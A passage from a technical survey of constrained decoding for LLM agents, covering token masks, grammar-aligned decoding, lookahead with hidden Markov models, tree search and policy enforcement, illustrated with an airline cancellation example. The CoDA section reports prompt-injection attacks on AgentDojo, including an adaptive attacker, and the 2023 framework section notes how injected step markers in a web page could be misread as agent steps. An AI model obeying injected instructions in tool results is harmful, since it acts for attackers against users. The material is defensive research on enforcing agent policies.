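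Suppose the airline agent has just opened a tool call, and the model gives the token "cancel" a probability of 0.60, "check" 0.30, "look" 0.08, and all other tokens 0.02 in total. The trace contains no flown-status check, so the mask removes "cancel", along with every token that doesn't begin a tool name. Renormalizing the remaining 0.38 gives "check" a probability of 0.79 and "look" 0.21, so the agent will probably run the missing check.

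The condition on M requires that the output can still be completed into a valid one, which is stricter than requiring that the output so far breaks no rule. If the only permitted reservation IDs are RES123 and RES456, the text "RES7" is not yet a forbidden ID, but it cannot be extended into a permitted one. For an automaton, the software can work out in advance which states can still reach an accepting state, and allow only tokens that lead to one of those states. It allows the end-of-output marker only where the output is complete. The finished text is then always valid, unless a length limit cuts it off first.

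The methods so far don't use the trace, but the cancellation rule depends on it. To include the trace, a program can rebuild the grammar before each call. It evaluates the policy over the trace for every tool and every reservation the agent has looked up, then writes the permitted combinations into the grammar. If only RES456 has passed the check, the grammar allows only "RES456" after "cancel", so the first-order rule becomes a short list for that call. This works when a program can list the permitted values, but not for a free-text argument such as the reason for a refund.

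### Tokens that do not line up with the grammar

A model's vocabulary comes from the statistics of its training text, so its tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar. A token can be a fragment of a tool name, or it can span several symbols, as when the single token `","` ends one argument and begins the next. The software therefore has to check each token's characters against the grammar.

The mismatch also creates loopholes in naive rules. A model can write "cancel" as one token or as "can" followed by "cel", so a rule that bans only the single token still allows the word. A mask computed from characters blocks both spellings, because it removes "cel" once the output contains "can". The reverse problem arises when a permitted tool and a forbidden one have names that begin the same way. If the agent may update a reservation's passengers but not its flights, the mask has to allow "update_reservation"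 and can block the forbidden tool only where the names diverge, by which time the output is already committed to an update.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents *GreatGramma*, a tool that works out before decoding which sequences of grammar symbols the model's tokens can form, and ignores the rest. The tool is about 800 lines of Python, and its developers argue that a small program is easier to test. They report that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs. A tool with such bugs can't guarantee that an agent follows a policy, even if the policy's rules are good.

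### Keeping the mask fast

Vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, and checking every token at each step would make decoding much slower. *XGrammar* (2024) reduces this work by checking most tokens in advance. For a given position in the grammar, the software can accept or reject most tokens without looking at the rest of the output, so it stores those results. While the model runs, it checks only the remaining tokens, which depend on context.

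This works well if the grammar stays the same, but an agent's grammar changes. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 requests, each with a random selection from 1,908 tools. No complete grammar recurred, but 80% of the grammar's parts had occurred before when each request had 100 tools, and 96% when it had 500. The engine therefore stores masks for the parts, and computes many of them only when the output first reaches the position where they are needed. Preparing a grammar took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the older XGrammar.

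The engine also handles the mixture of prose and tool calls that agents produce. It leaves the model's output unconstrained until a tag opens a call, then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until the call ends. In tests with four small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), the constraints raised latency by at most 6%. These are the developers' own measurements, but speed no longer looks like a serious objection to masking. A policy mask would also benefit from the reuse of parts, since the permitted tools and values can change after every tool result.

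### How masking distorts the choice

The mask guarantees valid output but has a drawback, as another example with invented figures shows. A customer has two reservations and wants RES123 cancelled. The agent has checked only RES456, so the grammar permits cancelling only that one. The agent can begin with step A, opening a cancellation, or step B, opening a flown-status check. The model gives A a probability of 0.9. After A, it almost always writes "RES123", so a valid continuation has a probability of only 0.01. After B, nearly everything it writes is valid.

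| First step | Model's probability | Probability of a valid continuation | Product | Share under masking | Share among the model's own valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cancel | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B: check | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 10% | 91% |

If the developer let the model write freely and discarded every invalid output, 9% of the remaining outputs would begin with A (0.009 out of 0.099), compared with 90% under masked decoding. The mask does not remove "cancel" because one valid completion exists. At the reservation number, it removes "RES123", and renormalization raises the probability of "RES456" from 0.01 to 1. The agent then cancels a trip the customer wanted to keep, without breaking any encoded rule.

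Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. Masking produces a complete valid output y with probability P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ). The correct probability is P(y) / Z, where Z is the total probability of all valid outputs and so is the same for each of them. Masking therefore inflates outputs that pass through steps where the allowed tokens had little probability. In the example, the product of the Zₜ is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B.

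Even with perfect sampling, the agent would cancel the wrong trip 9% of the time here, because the rule doesn't cover which reservation the customer meant. A developer could at least log Zₜ. A value of 0.01 at the reservation number is a strong sign that the mask is forcing a call the model would not have made. The software could then drop the call and let the agent ask the customer.

### Grammar-aligned decoding and what followed

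Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and demonstrated it in Mixtral-8x7B. They prompted the model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they used a mask to impose a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model often began with a 0, after which the grammar allowed only zeros.

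Correct sampling multiplies each token's probability by a second factor:

Q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ∝ P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · c(x₁…xₜ)

Here c is the probability that the model, generating without constraints from this point, would produce a valid output. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. Masking amounts to replacing c with 1 wherever it is above zero. Computing c exactly would require summing over all possible continuations and running the neural network on each, which is infeasible for all but very short text.

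Their algorithm, ASAp, learns c from repeated samples. It starts by setting c to 1 for every prefix that can still be completed, as the mask does. After each sample, it adds up the probability that the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates for the prefixes of that sample. In the airline example, one sample that begins with "cancel" lowers the estimate for "cancel" from 1 to 0.01, and the next sample would begin with "cancel" about 8% of the time. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows.

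ASAp can take very long to converge. Park and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on 36 problems with 2,000 samples each, and on some problems ASAp's distribution had barely moved by the end. ASAp came closer to the model's own distribution than masking did on two kinds of programming task, but ended up slightly further away on six parsing problems. Coming closer also didn't reliably produce correct answers, because it helps only where the model tends to be right. ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on bit-vector tasks but 73% less often on string tasks.

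For an agent there is a more basic difficulty. It needs one tool call, now, and ASAp's first sample is ordinary masked decoding. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of attempts:

- *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) traces the slowness of ASAp to the number of possible errors, which can grow exponentially with the length of the output, while ASAp has to run into each one before it can avoid it. The method, which Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) later presented at the NeurIPS conference, accepts some distortion in exchange for less computation.
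- *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) lets the model write without a mask, discards invalid outputs, and remembers their invalid beginnings so that later attempts avoid them. The accepted outputs follow the correct distribution exactly.
- *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approach a target distribution through a series of random changes.

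Other methods estimate future validity directly or revise earlier tokens, which adds computation to every call. Tuccio and colleagues move the extra computation into training instead. They train the model under the mask without labelled answers, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. They include the second score because probable outputs are often generic. The scoring uses the model's unmasked probabilities, since renormalization can make an output look likely when every step towards it was improbable.

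On three tasks (sign-language glosses, document classification and finding names in text), Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gained 9.8 points on average over plain masked decoding, with no extra computation per output. On two of the three tasks they matched or beat beam search, which tracks several candidate outputs at once. But the training is specific to a grammar and a task, and the experiments don't cover the harder case of a policy whose permitted values change after every tool result.

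### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

Besides distorting which valid output the model picks, the constraint may also make the model worse at the task itself. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions lowered accuracy on some tasks, which they attributed to weaker reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation and a remedy.

A tight grammar can leave a model no room to write out intermediate steps. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must compute the answer in a single step. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Determining whether one airport can be reached from another by connecting flights is probably not in that class. With space for intermediate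 steps, a suitable transformer can simulate any computation whose number of steps is polynomial in the length of the input. The proof of the limitation covers only grammars with finitely many valid outputs, and it concerns what a model can do in principle.

The remedy is to constrain only part of the output. The prompt instructs the model to put its answer between two delimiters, and the software applies the mask only between them. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths word problems whose answers are formulas instead of numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for four of the nine models.

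| Model | Answer only, no mask | Answer only, masked | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Comparing the first two columns of figures shows the effect of the mask alone. Across all nine models, masking a plain answer changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points, so the mask did almost no harm. For seven of the models, masked answers were less accurate than answers given after written reasoning. That loss comes from forbidding the model to reason in text before it answers.

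A second test, on FOLIO, supports the same conclusion. Models translated 203 reasoning problems into formal logic, using a grammar that let them reason in comments. With this grammar, masked decoding was more accurate than unmasked reasoning for all three models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 32% without masking to 39% with it, and to 46% with CRANE, mainly because far more of its formulas compiled.

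These are modest models, and Tuccio and colleagues say the damage is worst when the prompt is underspecified or the model follows instructions poorly. The mask changes little when a model already writes valid calls. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the mask does not change a valid output at all.

For tool calls, CRANE's remedy takes little extra work, because an engine such as XGrammar-2 already applies its grammar only after an opening tag. A model can escape the constraint by omitting CRANE's opening delimiter. In a tool-calling agent, no unconstrained call will run if the runtime executes only what is inside the tags, but the text outside them still reaches the customer unchecked.

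### A behaviour specification from 2023

An early attempt to control an agent with temporal logic worked at the level of whole steps. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents*, wanted to replace the custom code that developers wrote for every new kind of agent. In their framework the developer lists the agent's states, gives each a text marker such as "[Thought]" or "[Action]", and describes the permitted order with three operators: *next*, *until* and *or*. The ReAct pattern takes one formula:

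next(Question, until(next(Thought, Action, Action Input, Observation), Final Thought), Answer)

After the question, the agent repeats a cycle of thought, action, input and observation until it reaches a final thought, then answers. The framework turns the formula into a finite-state machine.

The decoding monitor described by Crouse and colleagues checks text after the model generates it, instead of masking tokens. The model writes a chunk of text, and the monitor splits it at the markers and checks their order against the state machine. If it finds an invalid transition, it discards everything from that point on, appends the prefix shared by all permitted next markers, and lets the model continue. For example, if "[Action]" and "[Action Input]" are both permitted, it appends "[Action". The monitor doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with models used through an API.

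The formula constrains only the order of step types, not the content of the steps. Even with separate states for checking and cancelling, the monitor would accept a cancellation after a check that returned "false" or concerned another reservation. The framework also relies on its markers never occurring in ordinary text, but it splits tool results by the same markers, so a web page containing "[Final Thought]" would count as a step of the agent.

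### Enforcing policies in a diffusion model

All the methods so far assume a model that writes from left to right, so the tool name is final before the arguments exist. Diffusion language models instead start from a sequence of masked or random tokens and refine the whole sequence over many steps. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, October 2026) uses this process to enforce policies with a system called CoDA. The paper addresses prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that AgentDojo tests.

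At each refinement step, the model predicts a probability distribution over tokens for every position. CoDA takes the most probable token at each position to form a provisional text, then parses it for parts that the policy governs, such as a tool name or a recipient. For those parts, it replaces the model's distribution with the closest one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that satisfies the policy. At a single position with a fixed set of allowed tokens, this is the same masked and renormalized distribution as in left-to-right decoding. CoDA uses the corrected prediction in the next refinement step.

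Values that span several tokens must be checked as a whole. Suppose the permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, tokenized as Al-ice and B-ob. Allowing each of the four tokens separately would also admit "Al-ob". CoDA stores the permitted values in a prefix tree and keeps only combinations that form a complete value. When it corrects a tool name, it also resets the arguments that belonged to the old tool, so the model writes them again.

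The policies are simpler than the airline's rules. For each user task, they list the permitted tools and enable constraints on sensitive arguments, whose permitted values come mostly from the user's request. Some also restrict the order of tool calls. In the travel tasks, for example, CoDA withholds a booking tool until a permitted search has returned the hotel's name. The policy is fixed before the agent reads any outside data, so an injected instruction cannot change it.

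Cardei and colleagues compared two sources of policies on AgentDojo. A model drafted the hand-made set, and people revised it over several rounds, partly in response to test results. Cardei and colleagues treat this set as an upper bound. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the other policies, each in one attempt, from the user's request and the tool descriptions. This took 5 to 9 seconds on average. An automated attacker could then rewrite each injection up to 100 times, using feedback from earlier failures. The table shows percentages for the model DiffusionGemma, with the range over the three policy writers.

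| Task group | Attacks succeeding: no policy | Hand-made | Model-written | Tasks completed: no policy | Hand-made | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 67 | 48–52 |
| Workspace | 29 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 52 | 46–54 |
| Travel | 74 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 69 | 60–66 |
| Banking | 78 | 0 | 9–13 | 54 | 44 | 51–55 |

With hand-made policies, no attack succeeded on either the first model or a second, LLaDA-2 Mini. The design nearly guarantees this result, provided the policies exclude everything the attackers want. The model-written policies better indicate how the method would work in practice, and they failed in banking. This is probably because the constraint on payment recipients does not apply when the user's request names no recipient, for instance when the account number is in a bill the agent has not yet read. With LLaDA-2 Mini, the policies written by two of the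 three models also let 3.7% of the Slack attacks through.

A guardrail that works through prompts instead of decoding let through 6% of the banking attacks, fewer than any of the model-written policies, and the agent completed 56% of the tasks. In Slack, 5% of attacks succeeded, compared with none under CoDA, but the agent completed 61% of its tasks. The argument for CoDA is that a fixed policy holds however the attacker phrases the injection, but that depends on somebody writing the right policy.

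When CoDA applied the same hand-made policies only at the last refinement step instead of throughout, the share of completed tasks fell from 67% to 35% in Slack and from 44% to zero in banking. A late correction changes the forbidden part, but the model can no longer adapt the text around it. Enforcing the policies throughout added almost no time in Slack but nearly tripled the time per task in Workspace, from 6.3 to 18.6 seconds.

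Early enforcement can still force a dangerous choice. If Alice is the only permitted recipient and the model is composing a message to Eve, the projection pushes the recipient towards Alice, who may then get a message meant for Eve. Cardei and colleagues did not run their policies as masks on a left-to-right model, where lists of permitted tools and recipients are also easy to enforce. It is therefore unclear how much of the protection comes from diffusion and how much from the lists.

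## Looking ahead so that the plan can still be completed

ASAp corrects the distortion caused by masking. It weights each token by the chance that the finished output will be valid, but it needs many samples to learn that chance. Another option is to estimate the chance with a second, much simpler model, for which a program can add up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

### Where the extra factor comes from

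Let α stand for "the finished output satisfies the rule". The definition of conditional probability gives

P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, α) = P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(α | x₁…xₜ) / P(α | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the software can leave it out and rescale at the end:

P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, α) ∝ P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(α | x₁…xₜ)

The result is the same weighting as in grammar-aligned decoding, with the lookahead P(α | x₁…xₜ) in place of c. An exact lookahead removes the distortion, because over a whole output each denominator cancels the lookahead factor from the step before. This leaves the model's own distribution, restricted to valid outputs.

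An exact lookahead is infeasible because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² continuations of only 20 tokens. Ctrl-G, the system presented in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), therefore takes only the first factor from the language model and computes the second with a hidden Markov model (HMM), an old and simple kind of sequence model. Earlier systems trained neural classifiers for the same purpose, but a classifier can't guarantee that the output follows the rule, and each new kind of rule needs new training data. Ctrl-G uses the same HMM for all rules, so each language model needs only one.

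### How the estimate becomes computable

At each position in the text, an HMM moves to a hidden state z with a probability that depends only on the previous state, then emits a token with a probability that depends only on z. An HMM would write poor prose on its own, but its advantage is that once the current hidden state is known, the earlier text adds nothing to the prediction of later text. Ctrl-G trains the HMM on samples from the language model so that the two have similar statistics.

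The rule takes the form of a finite automaton, which has the same convenient property: its current state s determines which continuations it will accept. A forecast therefore needs only z, s and the number of tokens left. Let Bᵣ(z, s) be the probability of ending in an accepting state with r tokens to go. Then

B₀(z, s) = 1 if s is accepting, and 0 otherwise

Bᵣ(z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · Σ_x P(x | z′) · Bᵣ₋₁(z′, δ(s, x))

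where δ(s, x) is the automaton's next state after token x. The software fills in this table backwards from r = 0 before the language model writes anything. During generation, a standard procedure called the forward algorithm gives the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. The lookahead is the average of the table entries, weighted by those probabilities:

P(α | x₁…xₜ) ≈ Σ_z P(z | x₁…xₜ) · Bₙ₋ₜ(z, sₜ)

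For an output of n tokens, an automaton with m transitions and an HMM with h hidden states, the running time grows as n · m · h² instead of exponentially in n.

A small example with invented figures uses whole actions in place of tokens. A plan must contain a flown-status check and must not cancel before it. The HMM has a single hidden state, so at every step it gives "check" a probability of 0.2, "look up" 0.7 and "cancel" 0.1. Once the plan contains a check, anything may follow and B is 1. Before that,

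Bᵣ = 0.2 · 1 + 0.7 · Bᵣ₋₁ + 0.1 · 0

which gives 0, 0.2, 0.34 and 0.438 for r from 0 to 3. Suppose the language model gives the next action probabilities of 0.6 for "cancel", 0.1 for "check" and 0.3 for "look up".

| Actions left after this one | Lookahead for "look up" | Chance of "check" with a mask | Chance of "check" with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.438 | 25% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 25% | 50% |
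| 1 | 0.2 | 25% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The mask does not make the check more likely until the last slot, where it forces it. The lookahead makes the check more likely from the start, and increasingly so as fewer slots remain. Zhang and colleagues show the same effect in prose, using a sentence that had to end in "in the park". A tool that only masks added the phrase to unrelated words, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

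### Why a poor estimate cannot break the rule

The HMM only roughly approximates the language model, but Ctrl-G's guarantee doesn't depend on its accuracy. If no continuation of a prefix satisfies the rule, every path through the automaton from that point ends in a non-accepting state. Every term in the sum is then zero, whatever the HMM's probabilities, so the token that produces that prefix gets a weight of zero.

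A prefix with a positive estimate always has at least one next token with a positive estimate, so the decoder doesn't reach a dead end. This assumes that a valid output exists within the length limit and that the HMM gives every token some probability. If the HMM wrongly assigns zero probability to a token, it can exclude valid outputs, but it can't admit an invalid one.

The quality of the HMM affects which valid output the decoder picks. Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on story editing, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and an HMM with 2 billion, trained on 5 million samples. The text had to include given phrases and stay within a word limit. Ctrl-G met both constraints every time, while GPT-4, which had them only in its prompt, met both in 59% of continuations and 27% of insertions into the middle of a story. Human raters who didn't know about the constraints gave GPT-4's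 continuations 4.26 points out of 5 and Ctrl-G's 3.96. For insertions, Ctrl-G scored 3.59 and GPT-4 scored 3.10.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and each system chose its most probable output from 128 samples, which would be slow for a live agent. The size of the automaton is a more serious obstacle for policies, because the time Ctrl-G takes per token grows roughly in proportion to it. Phrases and word counts need only small automata.

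### Separating the text from the actions

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to plans for household robots. The language model writes a JSON list of actions subject to two sets of rules. The syntax rules require the list to be well-formed and to name only existing actions and objects. The semantic rules concern the state of the room. For example, the robot must be holding an object and the container must be open before the action PUTIN, and the goal must hold when the plan ends.

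In principle, a single automaton over tokens could enforce both. But it would have to track the full state of the room through every bracket, quotation mark and fragment of a name, even though the room changes only when an action is complete. It would therefore need a state for every pairing of a syntax state with a room state. Automata with 7,000 and 50,000 states, for example, have 57,000 states between them but 350 million possible pairs. Those totals match what Yidou-Weng and colleagues report for a median task in the VirtualHome simulator, where the combined automaton's lookahead table would take up 107 terabytes of memory.

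Meta-Ctrl avoids the pairing by treating each complete action, such as OPEN(dishwasher), as one symbol, which the paper calls a meta-token. A parser converts the text into these symbols. The system allows only one standard spelling per action, so a sequence of actions determines its text and the other way round. The lookahead then separates into three terms, in slightly simplified notation:

P(α | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) · P(γ | text so far, a) · P(β | completed actions, a)

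Here a is an action that the current text might turn into. The first term is needed because a half-written name such as "PUT" could still become PUTIN or PUTBACK. The second is the probability that the text will satisfy the syntax rules γ. The third is the probability that the plan will satisfy the semantic rules β. It depends only on actions, so the software can compute it in a separate table that contains no tokens. The sizes of the two automata now add instead of multiplying. Memory falls from 107 terabytes to 1.6 gigabytes, and computation falls by a factor of about 1,900.

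The separation is exact, and only the HMMs that supply the terms are approximate. The HMM for actions models simpler sequences than a token-level HMM, with 132 symbols instead of 128,000 and an average plan length of 7.6 actions instead of 42.7 tokens. The semantic automaton can still become too large because it needs a state for every combination of object properties that it tracks. An airline customer with 20 reservations would cause the same explosion in the number of states as in an ordinary automaton.

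In one demonstration, a robot with a single gripper must put a mug, a cup and a pot into a closed dishwasher. Llama 3 8B alone writes a six-action plan to grab each object and put it in. All three PUTIN actions fail because the door is closed. Meta-Ctrl gives a lookahead of zero to PUTIN while the door is closed, and to ending the plan before all three objects are inside. Every valid plan must therefore contain OPEN(dishwasher). The decoder writes that action first, then the same six actions.

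The flown-status check has a similar place in the airline's plan, but it can return "false", whereas opening the door always works in Meta-Ctrl's automaton. Meta-Ctrl generates the entire plan without using any results, so it can't respond to a "false". A developer could rebuild the automaton from the new state after each tool result. Building it took about 3 seconds for a typical VirtualHome task, and decoding was then as fast as without constraints.

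### How much the language model contributes

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested the system on 342 VirtualHome tasks and 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, another household simulator. Task success means the plan reached the goal, and execution means it ran to the end without an illegal action. The table gives percentages. The last four rows use the same automata for syntax and semantics.

| Method | VirtualHome: task success | VirtualHome: execution | BEHAVIOR: task success | BEHAVIOR: execution |
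|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 21.3 | 23.6 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama with a syntax mask only | 1.4 | 97.3 | 12 | 20 |
| Classical planner with the benchmark's own action model | 47.2 | 84.6 | 13 | 37 |
| Search through the automaton, no language model | 83.8 | 93.1 | 31 | 77 |
| Llama with a mask for reachable goals | 81.7 | 87.5 | 33 | 85 |
| Llama with uniform lookahead | 90.7 | 97.7 | 36 | 89 |
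| Llama with trained lookahead (Meta-Ctrl) | 90.4 | 97.7 | 34 | 89 |

The main result is a rise from 21.3% to 90.4% on VirtualHome. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of nine recent models that the researchers ran without constraints, reached 87.9%. On BEHAVIOR, the result rose from 10% to 34%, far below the 84% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached without constraints.

With the syntax mask, plans ran without errors in 97.3% of the VirtualHome tasks but reached the goal in only 1.4%. The decoder always took the most probable token, which led it to the shortest well-formed ending. A plan that does almost nothing is unlikely to cause an error, so the error-free rate alone would make such a system look nearly perfect. In a related test, the task was to turn on a light, and the syntax-masked model wrote only that the person should be next to the light, which was already true.

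A plain search through the automaton, without a language model, solves 83.8% of the VirtualHome tasks, so most of the improvement over Llama alone comes from the rules and the encoded goal. Adding Llama with a mask that only rules out actions that make the goal unreachable lowers this slightly to 81.7%. Llama improves on the search only when combined with lookahead, by about 7 percentage points. According to Yidou-Weng and colleagues, it mostly contributes a sensible order of steps and choice of objects. The choice of model also matters little. Qwen3-8B solved 50.8% of the tasks alone and 90.7% with Meta-Ctrl, while Gemma-3-12B solved 47.5% alone and 89.4% with Meta-Ctrl.

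The language model doesn't reliably improve results. In a second kind of task, the system had to list intermediate states instead of actions. On VirtualHome, search alone reached 72.5% and Meta-Ctrl reached 89.9%. On BEHAVIOR, search alone reached 52%, more than any version with Llama, while Meta-Ctrl reached 36%. With 100 tasks, a gap of that size is probably not due to chance. A developer who has already encoded the rules and the goal should therefore run a search without a language model as a baseline before crediting the model for any success.

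The uniform lookahead also did surprisingly well, matching the trained one even though its HMM makes every symbol equally likely and so contains no knowledge of households or language. Its estimate is roughly the share of random continuations that reach the goal, which is higher for actions that leave more ways to finish. The trained HMM is limited by its training data. Some tasks require actions such as SLEEP and PLUGIN, which never occurred in the sample of about 100 million tokens from the model. An HMM that reflects this sample faithfully gives futures containing those actions a probability near zero, so it steers the agent away from steps that the rules require. An airline could have the same problem if its agent rarely checks the flown status unprompted, because an HMM trained on the agent's habits would give too little probability to futures that include the check.

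### Rules that the prompt does not supply

The difference between the two simulators comes mainly from what their prompts contain. A VirtualHome prompt lists properties for each object, such as whether the robot can open it or whether it has a plug. A program can recover 82% of the preconditions of the actions in the reference plans from these properties. BEHAVIOR's prompts don't list such properties, and a program can recover only 24% of the preconditions there.

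Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled part of the gap with a public object taxonomy that comes with BEHAVIOR, and added five general rules of their own. Under one of these rules, buckets and baskets have no lid, so the robot can't open them, but some of BEHAVIOR's reference plans do. In total, the rules reject 17 of the 100 reference plans, each because of one action.

When Meta-Ctrl judges a task infeasible, it drops the semantic rules and enforces only the syntax. The resulting plan is well formed, but its actions may be impossible. This applies to the 17 tasks just mentioned, and it may explain part of the 11% of BEHAVIOR plans that failed to execute. The fallback is reasonable for a benchmark, where a failed attempt does no harm. But if no compliant plan can cancel RES123, an airline's agent should tell the customer so or hand the case to a human, rather than continue with the cancellation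 rule switched off.

Even where the semantic rules apply, a legal plan may not reach the goal. With Meta-Ctrl, the share of gpt-oss-20B's BEHAVIOR plans that executed rose from 51% to 90%, but the share that reached the goal stayed at 40%. Results were better on a real robot arm, in three tasks with 20 attempts each. All 60 plans were valid, compared with 3 of 60 from Llama alone, and the robot completed 51. The other nine failed because of errors in perception and grasping. Since perception can be wrong, the automaton's starting state is only an estimate of what is on the table.

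### Searching ahead

Instead of forecasting with an HMM, a program can try out continuations and see where they lead. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of unfinished outputs. In each round it follows the most promising branch, extends it, scores the result, and updates the scores of all the nodes along the branch. At a node n, it chooses the token v with the highest value of

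Q(n, v) + c · P_mask(v) · √N(n) / (1 + N(n, v))

Q is the average score of earlier attempts through v, N counts visits, and P_mask is the language model's probability after masking. The second term steers the search towards tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and shrinks as the search visits them more often. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) combines this search with an answer set grammar, whose rules carry logical conditions. In BlocksWorld, for example, the rule that produces "pickup" requires the hand to be empty. A logic solver tests the candidate tokens at every step, and in the experiments it left between 1 and 15 of them. The grammar omits the goal because it would otherwise fit only one puzzle, so picking up a block and putting it down forever is valid under the grammar. To find plans that also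 reach the goal, the search scores them by their estimated remaining distance to it and penalizes long plans.

On 600 BlocksWorld problems, SEM-CTRL raised Llama 1B's score from 0% to 74.0% and Llama 70B's from 23.2% to 96.8%. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.5% without SEM-CTRL, but the difference from the 70B result wasn't statistically significant. Unlike o4-mini, SEM-CTRL guarantees that each plan is legal. It also generated fewer tokens per problem (589 against 1,544), but token counts exclude the solver's computation, which grows exponentially in the worst case.

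*SEM-CTRL* starts from a complete description of the puzzle, whereas the agent in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) starts by exploring a simulated home through camera images. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, decides where to look and proposes facts such as "the apple is in the fridge". A separate program accepts a location only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it. After exploring, the agent uses tree search to look for a plan that reaches the goal, with a mask determined by a PDDL description of the actions. It then carries out the plan without further feedback.

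With three Qwen3.5 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, this agent completed 94.5–99.5% of 200 VirtualHome tasks and 90.3–97.8% of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulator whose tasks require longer plans and have more objects to tell apart. When the 27B model chose each action directly from the current image, it completed 62.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 26.9% of the ALFWorld tasks. Meta-Ctrl was tested on different VirtualHome tasks, so its scores can't be compared with these.

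Both projects tested the mask and the search separately. The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The BlocksWorld figures come from a subset of 50 problems.

| | BlocksWorld, Llama 1B | BlocksWorld, Llama 70B | VirtualHome, Qwen3.5-27B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 30 | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Mask for legal actions | 6 | 40 | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Tree search | 12 | 46 | 99.0 | 29.2 |
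| Both | 76 | 98 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

On the VirtualHome tasks, whose successful plans average 6.4 actions and never exceed eight, either the mask or the search is enough on its own. On BlocksWorld and ALFWorld, neither works well alone. The mask keeps the agent from taking illegal actions but doesn't help it choose among legal ones, and a search without the mask mostly explores plans that can't run. Language model size clearly matters in BlocksWorld, where the same method solves 76% of tasks with 1 billion parameters and 98% with 70 billion.

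The embodied agent's ablation does not include a search without a language model, a control that was very informative for Meta-Ctrl. Since the agent already has a full action model and standard planning heuristics in its second phase, a conventional planner might do equally well from the same starting facts. The language model might then contribute mainly by finding those facts. Most of the remaining failures do occur during fact-finding, for instance when a fork blends into the tabletop and the agent never records it.

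Both projects guarantee only that the plan is legal. The search will almost certainly find a solution if it runs long enough, but the embodied agent stops after 250 seconds per task and returns the best legal plan so far, which may not reach the goal. An airline's agent would also need a reliable model of what each tool does. The effects of cancelling a reservation are predictable, but a customer's reply is not, and neither system plans for such uncertainty.

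### Constraints that the model writes itself

All the systems described so far rely on people to supply the rules. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues let the language model write them from the user's request. Each reasoning step pairs an intention with a condition that a program can check. In the board game Risk, the intention "reinforce a border" might be paired with the condition "place 5 troops on territory A". During tree search, the program discards candidate actions that fail the current condition. If none pass, it falls back to any action the game's rules allow.

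The researchers measured the distance between the resulting troop placements and those in 1,053 human examples, so lower scores are better. With GPT-4.1, plain tree search scored 0.76, the best prompting method 0.54 and the new method 0.51. On a subset of 100 examples, applying the conditions during the search scored 0.75 and took 9.8 seconds, while filtering only the finished candidates scored 0.86 and took 13.6 seconds. The gains elsewhere were small. For example, on a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was 70.2% accurate with the new method and 67.1% accurate with the next-best one.

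These conditions can't enforce a company's policy, since the model may misread the request or write a condition that excludes good actions. In computer-aided design and arithmetic, another language model even checks them. The conditions could still complement a policy. For example, "cancel only RES123", taken from the conversation, would protect an unflown reservation that the customer wants to keep, if the model understood the customer correctly.

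### Rules with a margin

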